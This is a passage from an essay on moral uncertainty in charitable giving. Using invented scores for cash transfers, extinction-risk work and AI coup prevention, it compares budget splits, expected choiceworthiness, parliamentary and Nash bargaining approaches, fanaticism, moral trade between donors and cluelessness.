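Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, pointed out in 2016 that a split need not be equal. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers the proposal that someone with 60 percent credence in a view that favours global health should give 60 percent of their donations to it. According to *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a person who mainly wants to guard against the worst case would divide their spending equally between two causes, whereas a person who maximises expected value would spend everything on one.

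Anyone who recommends a shared option should compare it with splitting the budget. If the donor gives a fraction *t* to cash transfers and the rest to extinction work, the egalitarian score is 1 + 9*t* and the longtermist score is 10(1 − *t*). The donor can choose *t* so that the split matches the shared option's egalitarian score, then check which of the two has the higher longtermist score.

| Shared option | Its scores (egalitarian, longtermist) | Share for transfers in the matching split | Longtermist score of that split | Better choice |
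|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup prevention | 4, 8 | One third | 6.7 | Coup prevention |
| Sharing AI profits | 7, 2 | Two thirds | 3.3 | The split |
| Less effective coup prevention | 3, 6 | Two ninths | 7.8 | The split |

A donor who split their money between the two favourites, with 70 percent for transfers and 30 percent for extinction work, would score 7.3 on the egalitarian view and 3 on the longtermist view. Both scores are higher than those for profit sharing, even though profit sharing does some good on each view and egalitarians rank it second of the four options.

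The test has a simple general form. With these favourites, a shared option beats the matching split only if

10*E* + 9*L* > 100

Coup prevention reaches 112 and profit sharing 88. If coup prevention's scores were 3 and 6, it would reach only 84. An option below 100 can't have the highest expected choiceworthiness at any credence, because at least one of the two favourites always scores higher.

### Diminishing returns

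These comparisons assume constant returns, so half the money does half as much good. That is reasonable for a gift that is small compared with what a field already receives. For example, adding $10,000 to the money that already goes to poor households will hardly change how much good the next dollar does.

The assumption is less safe for coup prevention, where a few large grants could pay for most of the people able to do the work. If the next dollar's value fell by more than about 11 percent on both views, coup prevention would no longer beat the split. The first grants to a neglected field might therefore be a robust choice even if later grants are not.

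Diminishing returns also make spending everything on one option less attractive. Suppose each option's score rises with the square root of its share of the budget, so that a quarter of the money does half as much good. Spending everything on coup prevention would still score 4 and 8. Giving a third to transfers and two-thirds to extinction work would score 6.6 and 8.2, which is better on both views. But splitting the money equally among transfers, extinction work and coup prevention would score 8.7 and 10.4. On these assumptions, coup prevention should get part of the budget but not all of it.

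### Parliaments and bargains

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that simple splits between worldviews can miss changes that would be better on every view. If returns are again constant and the donor gives the two views equal credence, an even split between transfers and extinction work scores 5.5 on one view and 5 on the other. Giving 70 percent to coup prevention and 30 percent to transfers would raise those scores to 5.8 and 5.6. Trading between worldviews could lead to such improvements, but Sempere calls this a hack and suspects a deeper problem with splitting.

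Bostrom (2009) suggested that one person can do this kind of trading by imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, added a voting rule. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a small minority something to bargain with and the majority a reason to compromise. The person then chooses the option with the most votes, so an option with little support can't win by luck.

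Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the parliament with a market. Each view's representative owns a share of the budget equal to that view's credence and may spend it freely, so the simple split is what happens without a deal. Representatives make a deal only if both prefer it. If *d* is the outcome without a deal, they choose the option *a* that maximises

[*E*(*a*) − *E*(*d*)] × [*L*(*a*) − *L*(*d*)]

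This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula in economics that tends to divide the gains from a deal evenly. The table gives each rule's result for the donor at three levels of credence.

| Credence in the egalitarian view | Likeliest view | Expected choiceworthiness | Simple split | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Extinction work | Extinction work | 20% transfers, 80% extinction work | 80% coup prevention, 20% extinction work |
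| 0.55 | Transfers | Coup prevention | 55% transfers, 45% extinction work | 62% coup prevention, 38% transfers |
| 0.75 | Transfers | Transfers | 75% transfers, 25% extinction work | 34% coup prevention, 66% transfers |

A donor who bargains gives coup prevention some money unless they are certain of one moral view. But coup prevention would get nothing if its scores were 3 and 6, because no deal could then improve on the simple split.

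Someone choosing a career can't easily divide it into percentages. In one version of the theory for such cases, the representatives bargain over each option's chance in a lottery, and the person takes the option with the highest chance. With the invented scores, the person would choose coup prevention at any credence from about 0.13 to 0.64, compared with 0.40 to 0.57 under expected choiceworthiness.

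The choice of rule matters less when a compromise is excellent. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) gives an example with two moral views. Under each view, its own preferred option scores 1, the other view's preferred option scores 0 and a compromise scores 0.7. Bargaining leads to the compromise whenever credence in each view is between 0.3 and 0.7. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would give the same result if the two scales were comparable.

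Bargaining also has a drawback, which is that the outcome can depend on how many decisions the representatives consider at once, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show. In their example, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work against extinction. One of her moral views gives much more weight to the first decision, and the other to the second. If she settles both together, each view's representative can give way on the decision that matters less to that view, but if she takes them one at a time, neither representative has anything to offer in exchange.

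Similarly, a foundation that bargained separately over every grant would miss compromises it could find in a whole year's budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should consider whole plans, as far as they can decide on them now. Jenny could easily settle both questions at once.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that a bargainer would be just as happy to toss a suitably weighted coin for the whole budget as to divide it. Most people who want to divide their donations probably wouldn't find the coin toss equally good. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness, but the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open.

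### When one view claims far higher stakes

So far, both of the donor's scales run from 0 to 10, which treats the two views as having about the same amount at stake. Some longtermists would reject that and could argue that the longtermist scores should be much larger, because far more people may live in the future than are alive today. Suppose they multiply those scores by 1,000.

This changes what the donor should do, although longtermists still prefer the same options. Anyone with more than about 0.15 percent credence in longtermism would now maximise expected choiceworthiness by funding extinction work. At 1 percent credence, extinction work scores about 101, coup prevention 84 and transfers 9.9. Coup prevention comes first only at credences between about 0.075 and 0.15 percent.

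Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Schmidt and Juijn's argument from a small probability of the total view relies on the same effect.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises when all the uncertainty is about facts, since a small chance of an enormous benefit can dominate those decisions too. They expect the best solution there to work for moral uncertainty as well, but admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory one. Limiting how good or bad an option can be would help, but it would make today's decisions depend oddly on past events.

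They also suggest dividing one's credence between different ways of comparing the views. For example, the donor might give a 90 percent chance to the longtermist's scaling and a 10 percent chance to one that makes the egalitarian scores 1,000 times as large instead. A longtermist point would then count, on average, about nine times as much as an egalitarian one, rather than 1,000 times. But the answer would depend heavily on the 10 percent figure, which seems hard to justify.

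When two views have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues favour rescaling their scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This removes the factor of 1,000, and coup prevention then ranks first for credences between about 0.35 and 0.52.

The drawback is that the result can depend on options that both views reject. Suppose someone proposes a reckless project with original scores of 0 and −50. Adding it widens the spread of longtermist scores so much that rescaling shrinks the longtermist differences among the other four options. A donor who gives the two views equal credence would then switch from coup prevention to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar case and suggest measuring the spread only among options that no alternative beats on both views.

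Some relational egalitarians may doubt that their view assigns scores to options. For views that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule, under which an option gets a point for each option ranked below it, weighted by credence in the view. Coup prevention loses its advantage under this rule because rankings leave out how close longtermists think it comes to their first choice. If the two views have equal credence, all four options tie. Otherwise, the top-ranked option of the view with more credence wins.

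Bargaining avoids the problem more directly. As Kaczmarek and colleagues show, multiplying one view's scores by 1,000 also multiplies every product in the formula by 1,000, so the same deal still wins. Each view's influence comes from its share of the budget, regardless of how high the stakes are on that view.

A longtermist could object that this ignores how high the stakes might really be. Avoiding fanaticism can also lead to inconsistent choices. Newberry and Ord note that a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so its choice may depend on which options it compares first. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that any way of handling uncertainty must give tiny chances too much weight, give them too little, or be inconsistent in this way. An egalitarian still has good reason to insist on bargaining or some form of rescaling.

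### Trades between donors

Two donors who are each sure of their own view can also make deals. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian in return for Victoria giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and both think the world is better as a result.

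Suppose an egalitarian and a longtermist have $1 million each, and the invented scores apply to each million. Without a deal, the egalitarian funds cash transfers and the longtermist funds extinction work, for a total of 11 points on the egalitarian view and 10 on the longtermist view. Under a deal, the longtermist moves all their money to coup prevention, which lowers the longtermist total by 2 and raises the egalitarian total by 3. In return, the egalitarian moves $375,000 from transfers to coup prevention, which lowers the egalitarian total by 2.25 and raises the longtermist total by 3. The totals are now 11.75 on the egalitarian view and 11 on the longtermist view, so both gain.

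Donors on opposite sides of an issue can still trade. Ord imagines two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000, one to a campaign for a gun control bill and the other to a campaign against it. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can work even if each believes their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each would then see the two campaign donations as equivalent to a single $500 donation to their own side, and would prefer the deal as long as a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

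Funders who want more data centres in democracies could make a similar deal with funders who support local opposition to them. Both might rather help hospitals install security updates than spend the same money working against each other.

Ord identifies trust as the main practical obstacle. Each side needs to know that the other has kept its promise, and receipts or money held by a third party could help with that. It's harder to know what the other side would have done without the deal. A longtermist funder that already planned to pay for coup prevention could ask egalitarians for a concession in return, and the egalitarians might never learn that the funder would have paid anyway. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between people who know each other's character.

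Ord notes that a person who believes an act is forbidden won't agree to do it as part of a deal. A relational egalitarian might therefore refuse to support combining AI development into a single project in exchange for a larger global dividend, even if the dividend would help a great many people.

### When nobody knows which way an effect goes

A donor may not know whether a score should be positive or negative. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves separates an easy form of this problem from a hard one. In the easy form, helping someone cross the road changes the timing of many later events, including which children people conceive, and one of those children could become a tyrant. But walking past could just as easily lead to a tyrant, so the two possibilities cancel out.

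In the hard form, there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but no clear way to weigh them. Malaria nets, for example, save lives, but they may change how fast a population grows, which could help or harm later generations.

Much of the work on AI and power could plausibly do either good or harm. Publicity about coups could lead to better safeguards or give someone ideas. A merger of AI companies could slow a dangerous race or give one leader control. Suppose the longtermist score for coup prevention could reasonably be anything from −3 to 8. If a donor gave the egalitarian and longtermist views equal credence, the expected choiceworthiness of coup prevention would be between 0.5 and 6. Cash transfers would score 5, so the donor couldn't say which was better. Transfers would be clearly better only if the donor's credence in the egalitarian view were above 0.57.

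Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) examines how far this uncertainty extends. It considers the rule that an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. Mogensen argues that someone who accepts the rule and cares about all future effects may be unable to say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children.

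Egalitarians who give distant effects little weight largely avoid this difficulty, but donors who are unsure about longtermism still face it. MacAskill and colleagues worry that if options can't be compared under one view, the problem could spread to every decision. Suppose someone is 99.99 percent certain of utilitarianism and has 0.01 percent credence in a view on which benefits to different people can't be compared. If an option counted as better only when it came out ahead under every possible way of filling in that view's missing scores, the person couldn't say that saving 100 lives was better than curing a stranger's headache. Rescaling the two views to have the same variance solves this case, because a view with so little credence then has little influence, but it wouldn't help a donor with 50 percent credence in longtermism.

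A more practical response is to prefer work whose effects are easier to predict, such as better tests for secret loyalties. The donor could also first fund research into which safeguards cause harm. At even credence, the donor would have good reason to fund coup prevention if they learned that the true longtermist score was close to 8, and good reason to choose something else if it was close to −3.
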